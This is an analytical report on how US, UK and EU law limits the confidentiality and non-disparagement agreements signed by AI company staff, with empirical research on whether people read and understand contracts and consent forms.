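The most direct limit on secrecy is an immunity that Congress added to trade secret law in May 2016, which appears as section 1833(b) in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. No one is liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee whose suspicion turns out to be wrong keeps the immunity. The disclosure may be indirect, such as through a lawyer. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it from the public. Someone who sues over retaliation may use the secret in that case on similar terms. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees.

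The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, nonprofits such as METR, or foreign governments' AI institutes. It also applies only to reports about breaches of law, so a researcher who believes that a model is dangerous but legal to release has no immunity for telling an official about its inner workings.

Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement that governs confidential information, or refer in it to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that doesn't give an employee this notice can still sue them and recover its losses, but it can't also collect legal fees or exemplary damages, a punitive award of up to twice the ordinary damages. A company that doesn't expect to sue its own staff loses nothing by leaving the notice out, and its staff may never learn that the immunity exists.

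The immunity shields people from liability under trade secret law, but National Law Review's *NDA Alert* concludes that it apparently doesn't cover other claims over the same disclosure, such as breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that some employees owe their employer). On that reading, a company could still sue for breach of the NDA, and the employee would have to persuade the court that public policy forbids the claim. The immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access. An engineer who breaks into a restricted project's files and hands them to an official may have a defence for the disclosure but not for the break-in.

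Rule 21F-17, which the OpenAI whistleblowers relied on in 2024, lets the SEC punish a company for the wording of its contracts. According to CustomsMobile's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, a company can break the rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who contacts the agency. The main exception protects what clients tell their lawyers.

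The SEC enforces this rule. Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023) counted nearly two dozen actions since 2015, including five in the latest fiscal year. Most were about language in agreements with employees. Companies involved include J.P. Morgan Securities, the property firm CBRE and the security company Brink's, according to PLI's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority?* (2026). The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

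The latest case closely resembles one of the allegations against OpenAI. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) found that between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer, including senior executives and staff in finance and legal, signed separation agreements that broke the rule by making them waive any award the SEC might pay for a tip. According to the law firm Troutman's published analysis (2026), the company had never enforced the clause and had removed it before the SEC got in touch. It still paid a civil penalty of $148,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that this was the first such case under Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chair, so the policy has survived a change of administration. The penalty comes to about $1,000 for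 each person who signed, which is trivial for a large retailer, though an AI company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. Staff at an AI company could use it if they believed the company had deceived its investors about safety testing. It would not help someone who objected to a reckless plan that the company had described truthfully to investors.

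Companies usually comply with rules like this by adding a carve-out, a sentence that exempts certain disclosures from the contract. A carve-out can make an otherwise unlawful document lawful. In August 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that applies labour law, decided a case about an arbitration policy at the grocery chain Ralphs. National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* (2026) reports that the majority upheld the policy partly because it contained a clause preserving the right to bring charges to the Board, which was clear and prominent enough for a reasonable employee to notice and understand. OpenAI's arbitration agreement has such a sentence, but the clause that Kirsch published does not.

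### Talk about pay, hours and harassment

American labour law protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) held that a company breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement that bans criticism or disclosure so broadly that the employee would give up this right. The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants it to overrule that decision. National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) describes her memorandum of 26 August and her brief in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*. Republicans have held a 3–1 majority on the Board since mid-August, and by custom it takes three votes to overrule a precedent. Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB* predicts that she will succeed on nearly all the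 decisions she has listed. In October, lawyers were still speculating about the reversal (Berman, *NY Severance Rules Persist Despite McLaren Macomb Threat*, 2026).

Even while *McLaren Macomb* stands, it protects AI staff only in part. It covers only employees who are not supervisors, which would leave out many senior researchers who run teams. It also concerns working conditions, whereas most warnings about AI concern what the product might do to other people. Some complaints involve both, such as one that managers gave a safety team three days to do three weeks of testing.

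California has its own rules, independent of the NLRB. Employers there may not require employees to stay silent about working conditions as a condition of employment, although this does not give anyone a right to reveal trade secrets. A separation agreement may not stop an employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual harassment or assault if the person signed before the dispute arose. The Act still allows a settlement signed afterwards to require silence.

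Lawmakers have overridden private contracts more readily for harassment than for almost any other subject, and Britain is about to go further. From January 2027, any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer will be void to the extent that it stops the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responded. The Prime Minister's Office announced the date, brought forward from September 2027, in *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* on 24 November 2026. According to the law firm VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026), the rule covers non-disparagement clauses, voids only the offending part of a clause, and will apply only to agreements made after it starts.

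Several details are still missing with a month to go. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers allow an "excepted agreement", an NDA that could validly cover even harassment if it met certain conditions. The government has proposed that the worker must have asked for the NDA, that it cover only past conduct, and that there be a 14-day cooling-off period. Mondaq's *UK Employment Law Reform Update* (2026) adds that the worker's legal advice would have to be in writing and explain the NDA's effect and legal limits. Those conditions would do much to ensure informed consent, but ministers have confirmed none of them, and the Prime Minister has promised that there will be no exceptions. Eastern Eye's *Burnham moves to curb gagging orders after Brand conviction* reports that the women and equalities minister conceded that freelancers will have to wait.

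The new rule changes less for AI researchers than the headlines suggest. It contains no provision on dangerous technology, and the UK government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements* factsheet confirms that companies may keep using NDAs to protect commercially sensitive information. The rule does not cover the DeepMind clause that Kirsch signed in 2024, which is too old. A new hire who signs an NDA with a British AI lab in February will be free to describe harassment by a manager, but the rule will give them no new freedom to disclose that the manager released a model without testing.

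### Section 43J

British staff who want to warn about danger have to rely on an older law. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any provision in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This holds even if the agreement contains no exception for such disclosures. The section applies to settlement agreements as well as job contracts, and the Act's definition of a worker includes many contractors and agency staff. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on two tests.

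A disclosure qualifies for protection under British law only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, environmental damage or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Ashurst's *The Employment Rights Act* (2026) reports that sexual harassment was added to the list in April 2026. Danger to health or safety counts even if nobody has broken a law, which makes the British list more useful to AI staff than the American trade secret immunity.

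Two words in the test, "information" and "likely", could cause trouble for researchers. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that to count as information, a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to show the kind of failure the worker alleges. A general warning that AI may kill everyone would probably not qualify, however sincere. The danger must also have happened, be happening or be likely to happen, and in *Kraus v Penna* the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" in this part of the Act as more probable than not. Many researchers who are frightened of advanced AI put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, which is below that threshold. A researcher with that view would do better to point to a present failure, such as a safeguard that doesn't work, than to the catastrophe it might allow.

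The second test depends on whom the worker tells. It is easily met if they tell their employer, or a lawyer while getting legal advice. A worker may also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have named for the subject, if they reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within the regulator's remit. British regulators mostly cover sectors such as finance or medicines, so someone worried about a model's general capabilities may find that none clearly covers the subject.

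The law protects workers who go to the press only under much stricter conditions. The worker must again believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also meet one of three further conditions: they have already told the employer or a regulator substantially the same thing, they reasonably expect to suffer if they do, or, where no regulator covers the subject, they reasonably fear that the employer will hide or destroy evidence. If the failure is exceptionally serious, these further conditions do not apply, though a tribunal would still ask whether it was reasonable to tell that particular recipient.

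Kirsch complained about the DeepMind clause internally before he published it, which is the order the Act favours. The Act less clearly protects disclosure of a contract clause than disclosure of a danger or a crime. He could argue that the clause tends to show deliberate concealment, but a tribunal might ask what the clause had concealed.

The whistleblowing charity Protect calls the section "not a magic bullet" in its *43J* guide. Part of the difficulty is that a worker has to judge all of these points before speaking, and a tribunal will judge them later with the company's lawyers present.

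Article 24 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive similarly requires member states to ensure that no policy, form or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights the Directive gives. Under Article 21, people who report a breach are not liable for breaking a secrecy promise if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields rather than dangers in general. The EU's AI Act extends it to infringements of that Act.

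### Classified work

Staff who need a security clearance, for instance to work on a classified Pentagon contract, make a separate promise to the US government. The usual agreement, Standard Form 312, lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing, and it assigns to the government any money the signer earns from an unauthorised disclosure. The employer cannot release anyone from it, so an email like the ones OpenAI sent in 2024 would not change a former employee's duty to the government.

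The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised on joining not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without asking. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still awarded the government all his profits, ruling that he had violated a position of trust. A private company would normally have to prove its losses from a breach. The duty to submit writings in advance comes mainly from the CIA's own agreements and those for the most sensitive intelligence programmes, so not everyone with a clearance has it.

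Public-interest exceptions are narrower for government secrets. The US government's non-disclosure form now has an exception for existing whistleblower laws, but these cover disclosures to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, not to the press. In Britain, a disclosure that is itself a crime cannot be a protected disclosure. Unauthorised leaks covered by the Official Secrets Act are generally crimes, so section 43J does not help the people who make them.

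### Five things a departing researcher might say

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company after three years. She signed a broad confidentiality agreement on her first day. On her last day, she signed an exit agreement with a lifelong ban on criticism. Neither agreement contains exceptions. She has never managed anyone and holds no security clearance. She wants to say five things, and the legal results depend on whether she worked in California or London.

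| What she wants to say | In California | In London |
|---|---|---|
| To the public: judging by what it has published, the company is moving too fast | The ban on criticism probably holds | The ban probably holds |
| To a newspaper: managers marked down testers who refused to work weekends | She is probably free to say it for now | The contract probably holds, unless she can show danger or illegality |
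| To a financial regulator: the company told investors about safety tests that it never ran | She is free to report it | She is free to report it |
| To a newspaper: in an unpublished test, the model gave beginners useful help in making a pathogen | The contract probably holds | She may be free to say it |
| To anyone outside: how the company's unpublished training method works | Forbidden | Forbidden |

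Oddly, an opinion that rests on public facts gets the least legal protection, because nearly every exception described above covers information about wrongdoing or danger, and such an opinion contains none, or none that is new. In practice the company might not sue, since it would have to prove the loss that one more critic had caused. The threat to vested equity in OpenAI's papers therefore mattered more than the promise to pay damages, because OpenAI would not have needed to prove a loss to block a sale of shares.

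In California, she would have to get past two agreements to tell her story about weekends. The state's rule against gagging staff about working conditions stops the first-day agreement from blocking it. To challenge the exit agreement she needs *McLaren Macomb*, and she would lose that argument if the NLRB overruled it. In London, no general law protects talk about hours. If the testers were so exhausted that they were missing dangerous faults, she could describe this as a risk to health or safety and try to meet the conditions for going to the press. She would be in a stronger position in both places if the story were about harassment, though the new British rule would help only if she signed after it took effect.

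The third statement would damage the company most, but it is also the safest for her to make. Rule 21F-17 stops the company from using either agreement against a report to the SEC, and the trade secret immunity covers any technical detail she needs to include. From London she could go to the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator for financial markets, and section 43J would void both agreements insofar as they forbid this. The SEC is not on Britain's list of prescribed persons, so a London researcher who prefers to report to the SEC would rely on the American rule, which protects any "individual" and does not mention where they live.

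The law in California and London differs most over the pathogen test. In this version of events nobody has broken a law and the recipient is a newspaper, and either fact is enough to rule out the trade secret immunity. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, bars contracts that prevent staff from making certain reports of catastrophic risk, but it covers only reports to the authorities or inside the company. She could still argue that public policy forbids the company to enforce its NDA, but she could not be confident of winning. In London the test result counts as specific information about a danger to health. If she has already raised it with the company, takes no money for the story and leaves out anything that would help a reader repeat the experiment, she has a respectable case that the disclosure is protected. Her case would be stronger if she had tried a regulator first.

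She has no defence for her last statement in either place. An American who takes a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to 10 years in prison under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, or up to 15 if the theft is meant to help a foreign government. England has no general crime of trade secret theft, so the company would sue for breach of confidence. But passing on a trade secret for a foreign power has been an offence there since the National Security Act 2023.

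English courts have long let employees take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, but not their employer's trade secrets. Some knowledge is hard to classify, such as knowing that a promising approach to training does not work. Contracts that claim all "know-how", as xAI's does, try to settle the question in the company's favour. In California, such a broad claim can make the confidentiality terms unenforceable, because the state voids most agreements that stop people from working in their trade. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeal court applied this rule to confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a securities trader from ever working in his field again, and held them unenforceable.

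## Do signers understand long terms, and what do they do when they misjudge them?

The legal limits on secrecy agreements help an employee only if she knows roughly what she signed and how a court would treat it. An employee who never noticed a ban on criticism can break it by accident, and one who wrongly believes that a void clause binds her may keep quiet when the law would have protected her. Most research on these mistakes concerns people who use websites, join medical trials or sign noncompetes, which bar a worker from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. There is little evidence about AI staff, so conclusions about them depend largely on how closely they resemble the people in those studies.

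### Whether people read

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. Participants could not skip the terms of service, but they spent an average of only 51 seconds on them. The terms ran to 4,316 words, according to IBTimes UK, so reading them in that time would have required a speed of about 5,000 words a minute. One clause took the user's first-born child as payment, and others let the company share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms.

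Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a participant who said it was "a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages". Most participants praised the quick-join button. Obar concludes that shorter or simpler policies would not be enough, because people see the notice as an obstacle to what they came to do. A new hire handed an NDA before starting work is in much the same position.

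Real shoppers read even less than people shown an invented website, although people may take more care when their own money is at stake. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part.

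Bakos and colleagues tested the informed-minority hypothesis, which economists use to argue against regulating standard contracts. It holds that a few careful buyers protect everyone else, because sellers in a competitive market need their business. One or two in 1,000 is probably too few for that. Secrecy can weaken this protection at AI labs, even though they compete hard for a small number of researchers and would notice if even a handful refused a clause. OpenAI's old release forbade signers to mention it, so a careful reader who signed could not warn the next person. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism was in place for at least two years before a departing researcher published it.

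*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) provides the closest evidence on employment. The researchers worked with a finance company to make about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, whose first task was to screen CVs for up to one paid hour. Every contract contained an NDA. Some recruiters, chosen at random, got a contract with no noncompete, while others got one with a noncompete on page seven, where such clauses usually sit. A third group got a noncompete that the company mentioned in its first message, put on the first page and made them sign separately.

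Half of those who opened the contract with the noncompete clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. People offered this contract accepted the job about as often as people offered no noncompete at all. When the company made the clause conspicuous, acceptance fell by 15%, about as much as it would have after a pay cut of $12 an hour. So the applicants cared about the clause, but most of them needed it pointed out.

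These people handled hiring for a living, so unfamiliarity with job contracts doesn't explain much. But it is sensible not to study a contract closely for an hour's work, and a researcher who joins an AI lab for several years has far more reason to read carefully.

Even people consenting to medical research often don't read the form. *Interactive Informed Consent*, a trial of computer-based consent, describes a study in a hospital emergency department in which 1,312 people agreed to take part in a survey about violence between partners. Only 53% read any of the two-page form, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. But a research assistant had already described the study to them aloud, so the people who skipped the form still knew something about it. No general rule requires employers to talk new hires through an NDA.

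### How long the reading would take

Lack of time explains less of this than one might expect. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) gives the average adult reading speed as 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person can read about 10 words in 2.6 seconds. One consent form from the trial has 7,080 words on 21 pages, or about 337 words a page. If the seventh page of the recruiters' contract was similar, it would take about 85 seconds to read, and half of the recruiters can have read no more than 3% of it.

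AI companies rarely publish all the documents their staff sign, so any figure for the length of a full set is an assumption. If the confidentiality and invention agreement, the arbitration agreement and the equity documents total about 12,300 words, the combined length of NameDrop's two policies, reading them once would take 52 minutes. A careful reader might need twice as long, about an hour and three-quarters, because contracts are slow to read.

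Staff can read such an agreement within a working day, though perhaps not comfortably on their first day, which is about when xAI engineer Xuechen Li signed his. The seven days that OpenAI gave departing staff were easily enough for reading, but the main difficulty was getting legal advice in time. Statutory waiting periods also make more sense as time to get advice than as time to read.

### Whether readers understand

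Medicine has the best evidence on understanding, because researchers there have asked participants what they had agreed to. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 such studies covering 135 groups of participants. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and about 75% that taking part was voluntary. Fewer, 67%, understood the risks and side-effects, and 55% could name at least one. About half (52%) understood that chance decided which treatment they got (randomisation).

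The studies behind these averages differ widely, and other reviewers have found lower figures. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) quotes a review of work from 1961 to 2006 that put understanding of the right to withdraw at only 44%. Tam and colleagues think their own figures are higher than earlier ones partly because they counted only clinical trials and left out patients with cognitive deficits. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, also judged patients' understanding to be limited. In an older study of research patients in American veterans' hospitals, 28% did not know that they were research subjects, although all of them had signed consent forms on file.

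Tam and colleagues found that trial participants' understanding had not risen over 30 years, despite many attempts to improve consent. They suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, that trials have become more complicated, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that the data were too weak to show a gain. Participants also scored lower on several points when they had to explain them in their own words than when they chose from a list of answers.

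The usual check on an employment contract is weaker than either method, because the signer only has to declare that they have read and understood it. Such a declaration is poor evidence of understanding, as a study by Emanuel and colleagues shows. They gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial, then asked them 14 questions to answer from memory. Participants who read the original form answered 66% of the questions correctly on average, although 93% of them said they felt well informed or very well informed.

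The original was the 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real trial. The researchers cut it to 14 pages, replaced hard words and added tables and timelines. Readers of this version got 79% of the answers right, against 66% for the original. When asked for the drug's most common risk, 68% answered correctly, compared with 31% of those who read the original. Readers of a third, three-page form got 69% right, and the difference from the original could easily be due to chance. Shortening a document is not enough on its own, since the three-page form left people wanting more information about what the study involved.

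All of this took place online with healthy volunteers, who had no illness to worry about and couldn't ask anyone questions. In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve consent. They concluded that the most effective method available seemed to be having a member of the research team or a neutral educator spend more time talking with each participant. Better forms and multimedia had only limited success.

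Nishimura and colleagues later reviewed randomised trials of 54 such attempts and found a little more benefit from better forms. They measured gains in standard deviations, which allow comparison between tests with different scoring. Better forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. But the gain was 2.23 in simulated studies and only 0.57 in real ones, where it could have been due to chance. The difference may arise because people who are pretending to consent read a new form more attentively than people who have a decision to make.

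Longer discussion significantly improved understanding in three of six trials. In one of these, cancer patients who got an extra telephone call from a nurse scored 83%, while those who did not scored 66%. The average gain is uncertain because Nishimura and colleagues give it as 0.53 standard deviations in their summary and 1.03 in their results. Video and computer presentations had mixed results in their review. A newer review, *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context*, is more favourable to electronic consent, which improved understanding in 11 of 15 studies.

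Another method is to test people and correct their mistakes. In one trial, elderly volunteers who had to retake a quiz whenever they got something wrong reached 89%, while those who took it once scored 69%. But Nishimura and colleagues found only three properly randomised trials of this method, and the other two showed no significant gain. In much of the remaining research, only people who failed the first quiz took a second, so their results cannot be fairly compared with a control group's.

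None of these trials tested an NDA, which is harder to understand in that a signer can follow every sentence and still not know what she is free to say. A trial participant can learn that the drug's most common side-effect is bleeding or nausea, and a quiz can check the answer. An AI researcher needs to know whether a remark about the mood in the office "relates to" proprietary information, or whether a tribunal would see an unpublished test result as evidence of danger, and lawyers may disagree about such questions.

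### How the same person can worry too little and then too much

Cowgill and colleagues offer a simple model of how people misjudge a contract. A worker weighs the pay, w, against how much she dislikes the job, d, which is a negative number. She also subtracts an expected cost for the clause. This is the chance she gives to the contract containing it, p, times the chance she gives to the company enforcing it, q, times what she would lose if it did, k. She takes the job if

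w + d − pqk ≥ 0.

The paper models noncompetes but says its model may apply to NDAs too. Suppose an AI researcher would lose $200,000 if she broke a ban on criticising the company and the company enforced it. When she is hired, she skims the contract and thinks there is a 5% chance that it contains such a ban and a 20% chance that the company would enforce one. At that point, criticising the company has an expected cost of 5% of 20% of $200,000, or $2,000, which is trivial beside her salary. When she leaves years later, the company sends her a letter reminding her of the clause. She is now certain that it exists and thinks enforcement is 80% likely, so the expected cost rises to $160,000.

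The clause has not changed between the two dates. If a court would never enforce it, her estimate was too high both times, but the error had almost no effect on her at first and now keeps her quiet. These figures are invented, but the recruiters in the experiment behaved similarly. After they had finished their work, a competitor of the first company offered them more work. At first the researchers detected no effect of the noncompete on who accepted. Then the first company messaged its departing workers to remind them of their obligations. From then on, recruiters with a noncompete were much less likely to work for the competitor. The paper reports a difference of 36% for those with the conspicuous clause and 52% for those with the clause on page seven.

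Noncompetes held people back even in states whose courts will not enforce them. The recruiters faced no legal risk anywhere, because the researchers had required the company never to enforce the noncompetes or the NDAs. Signing the less visible clause reduced a worker's earnings from the two companies by 6.1% on average, and by 14% for those who had skipped the clause entirely. OpenAI's exit papers were also a reminder, and a much more forceful one, because they came with a threat to the departing employee's equity.

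The last stage of the experiment is relevant to how companies withdraw such clauses. The researchers released some recruiters from their noncompetes early, again at random, and those recruiters were 20% more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than those still waiting for release. This suggests that a clear release changes what people do. Neither OpenAI's statement that it "does not intend to enforce" an agreement nor Google's internal assurance about its lifetime clause is quite as clear.

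Removing the noncompetes did not make recruiters more likely to leak the first company's secrets to the second. Cowgill and colleagues take this as a sign that NDAs alone can protect confidential information. But every contract included an NDA, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the NDAs from other possible explanations, such as the recruiters' honesty.

### Faith in the fine print

Reminders of a contract's terms have more effect on workers who don't know the law. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, show that employees tend to believe that clearly unenforceable noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable. Even workers in California generally don't know that courts there do not enforce noncompetes. This mistake probably leads people to turn down better jobs, and it makes them think their employer is more likely to take legal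 action. In a nationally representative survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force, workers with noncompetes often gave the clause as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer, even in states that do not enforce noncompetes.

Prescott and Starr tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell people the law. Learning whether their noncompete was enforceable changed employees' beliefs and what they expected to do. But employees who learned that theirs was unenforceable still gave it some weight when deciding about a new job. Some may doubt that a judge would side with them, and others may feel that they ought to keep a promise whatever a court would say.

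A 2020 article by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers in the *Stanford Law Review* supports the second explanation. They gave members of the public stories in which a seller lied to a customer, who then signed a contract without noticing that its fine print contradicted the lie. Although deceived customers often have a good legal claim, people without legal training mostly thought the customer had consented and a court would enforce the contract as written. People with legal training disagreed. The fine print also made people less willing to sue, complain or tell others what the company had done.

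Telling others is the response that matters most for whistleblowing. Even an unenforceable contract may benefit a company if former staff feel they have no right to complain. However, the stories were about shopping, and the people who read them had lost nothing themselves. Someone who has seen a danger at work may be much angrier and less inclined to blame themselves for signing.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, provides the best field evidence that NDAs keep people quiet. It examines how reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, changed after California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws limiting the use of NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct such as harassment. Workers in those states gave their employers lower ratings and mentioned harassment more often. If the NDAs had not affected what workers wrote,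 narrowing them should have changed little.

The laws followed the #MeToo movement, when people everywhere were becoming more willing to talk about harassment. The researchers compared the three states with others to allow for this trend, but states that legislate may differ from those that don't, and the researchers cannot rule out that attitudes shifted more in the states that acted. The laws also dealt with misconduct that any worker can recognise, whereas fewer people see information about unsafe AI models, and NDAs may still cover it as a trade secret. The results are therefore weak evidence that narrowing NDAs at AI labs would release a similar amount of information.

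### What AI staff know

Direct evidence about AI staff is mostly about their employers' internal policies on reporting concerns, and very little of it is about their contracts. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on developers to publish those policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff and contractors at frontier AI companies. It reports that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. In an anonymous survey that AIWI also ran, one respondent wrote of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

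AIWI does not say how it found the people it interviewed or surveyed, or how many there were, so "a large share" could mean six out of ten or 60 out of 100. People who answer questions from a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI has an interest in showing that the present policies don't work. The interviews are reasonable evidence that some staff at several companies are in this position, but they can't show how common it is.

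According to at least one former insider, a company automatically told managers when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is accurate, staff could not learn their rights without revealing their interest in them, and choosing not to learn them would have been reasonable.

The company Gladstone AI held a much larger set of conversations for a report on AI risk commissioned by the US State Department. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, writes that the report's authors spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but does not say how many of the 200 worked at the labs. The conversations were about safety and security rather than contracts, and they were not a survey. Jeremie Harris, a co-author of the report, said that many of the people who shared concerns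 thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly, which is a reason to stay silent even for someone who fully understands her contract.

The Google DeepMind staff overlooked the lifetime clause, and the former OpenAI employee misjudged what the company's release covered. Their mistakes were much like those of the recruiters and the trial participants. But these cases became known because of a scandal, and nobody knows how many colleagues read the same documents and understood them.

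The companies could cheaply check whether staff understand their agreements by giving everyone a short anonymous quiz on what the agreements allow. AIWI says companies should publish evidence such as surveys of whether staff know, understand and trust the reporting system, and that no major AI company publishes these measures.

### Whether the results apply to researchers who can hire lawyers

Unlike most of the people in these studies, AI researchers are highly educated, have agreements that can affect millions of dollars, and can easily afford an hour of a lawyer's time. Each of these differences should help, though by different amounts.

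Education helps people understand a document, but only somewhat. Tam and colleagues found that less educated participants were less likely to understand randomisation and the freedom to withdraw. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, having a postgraduate or professional degree raised the odds of a high score by about 31%, while getting the 14-page form raised them by 57%. Expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee understanding either. Nishimura and colleagues include a 1969 experiment in which 44 hospital employees scored 45% on the usual consent form and 67% on a shorter one. A doctorate in machine learning is probably worse preparation for an invention agreement than a hospital job is for a consent form.

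High pay does not seem to make people negotiate much. Starr, an economist who has worked on several of these studies, told a US Senate committee that noncompetes are most common in high-wage jobs and that workers rarely negotiate over them. He also said that employers regularly present noncompetes when workers have few other options. Most AI researchers currently have other options because rival labs are eager to hire them, but they have less choice on the day they leave if refusing to sign means losing their shares.

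Access to a lawyer should make the most difference to beliefs about enforceability, because people with legal training did not share the public's belief that fine print is enforceable. A lawyer could easily have told the recruiters in California that their noncompetes were unenforceable. But people ask a lawyer about a clause only if they have noticed it and think it matters, which is probably not true of most people at the hiring stage. Even good advice may be inconclusive, because a lawyer can say with some confidence that an agreement cannot stop someone from reporting to the SEC, but not whether a court would protect someone who gave an interview about an unpublished test.

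Money can also keep people quiet when they understand their contracts. A former employee might have $2 million of vested equity and a lawyer who correctly tells her that she has a 5% chance of losing it if she speaks. Her expected loss is $100,000, and most people would dislike the gamble more than that figure suggests. She may well keep quiet even though she has read the contract and judged the risk correctly. Studies of low-paid or casual workers miss this kind of silence because their participants have much less to lose. Among senior AI staff, it may matter more than any misunderstanding, at least where a company can take away their equity.

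Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who understood the terms and refused them, at the risk of losing most of his family's wealth. His decision shows that informed refusal is possible, but not that it is common. Because refusing risked so much money, his case is also weak evidence of whether other people agreed freely.

The studies probably apply most directly to data labellers and content moderators, who are unlikely to have a lawyer to ask. A single message from a company that had no power to enforce anything led many of the American recruiters to turn down paid work. Where workers already fear their NDAs as much as many Kenyan labellers do, an employer might get the same result without sending a message.

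## Do research ethics rules on informed consent cover staff?

Medical researchers closely study how well participants understand what they agree to because their rules make understanding a condition of valid consent. No such rules apply to an employer who gives someone an NDA, and research ethics rules normally don't cover an engineer who trains AI models. This changes when a company experiments on its own staff or records them to gather training data, as xAI did in 2025 and Meta in 2026.

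### What the codes require

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment set out the ten principles of *The Nuremberg Code*, the first of which is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and must know the purpose and length of the experiment and the hazards that researchers can reasonably expect. Everyone who initiates, directs or helps to run the experiment has a personal duty to make sure the consent is sound and may not delegate it. Subjects must also be free to stop if they feel unable to go on. Shuster (1997) argues in *Fifty Years Later* that the judges built these principles around the subject rather than the doctor.

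The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. In the new version, the association calls people in studies "participants" instead of "subjects" and asks everyone involved in medical research, including those who aren't doctors, to follow the Declaration. Researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, even after the participants have consented. The Declaration covers only medical research, including research on identifiable human tissue and data.

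The 1979 Belmont Report, available in full from HHS, the US health department, bases consent on respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. It also calls for fairness in choosing who bears the burdens of research, and warns against selecting people "simply because of their easy availability", a description that fits a company's own staff well.

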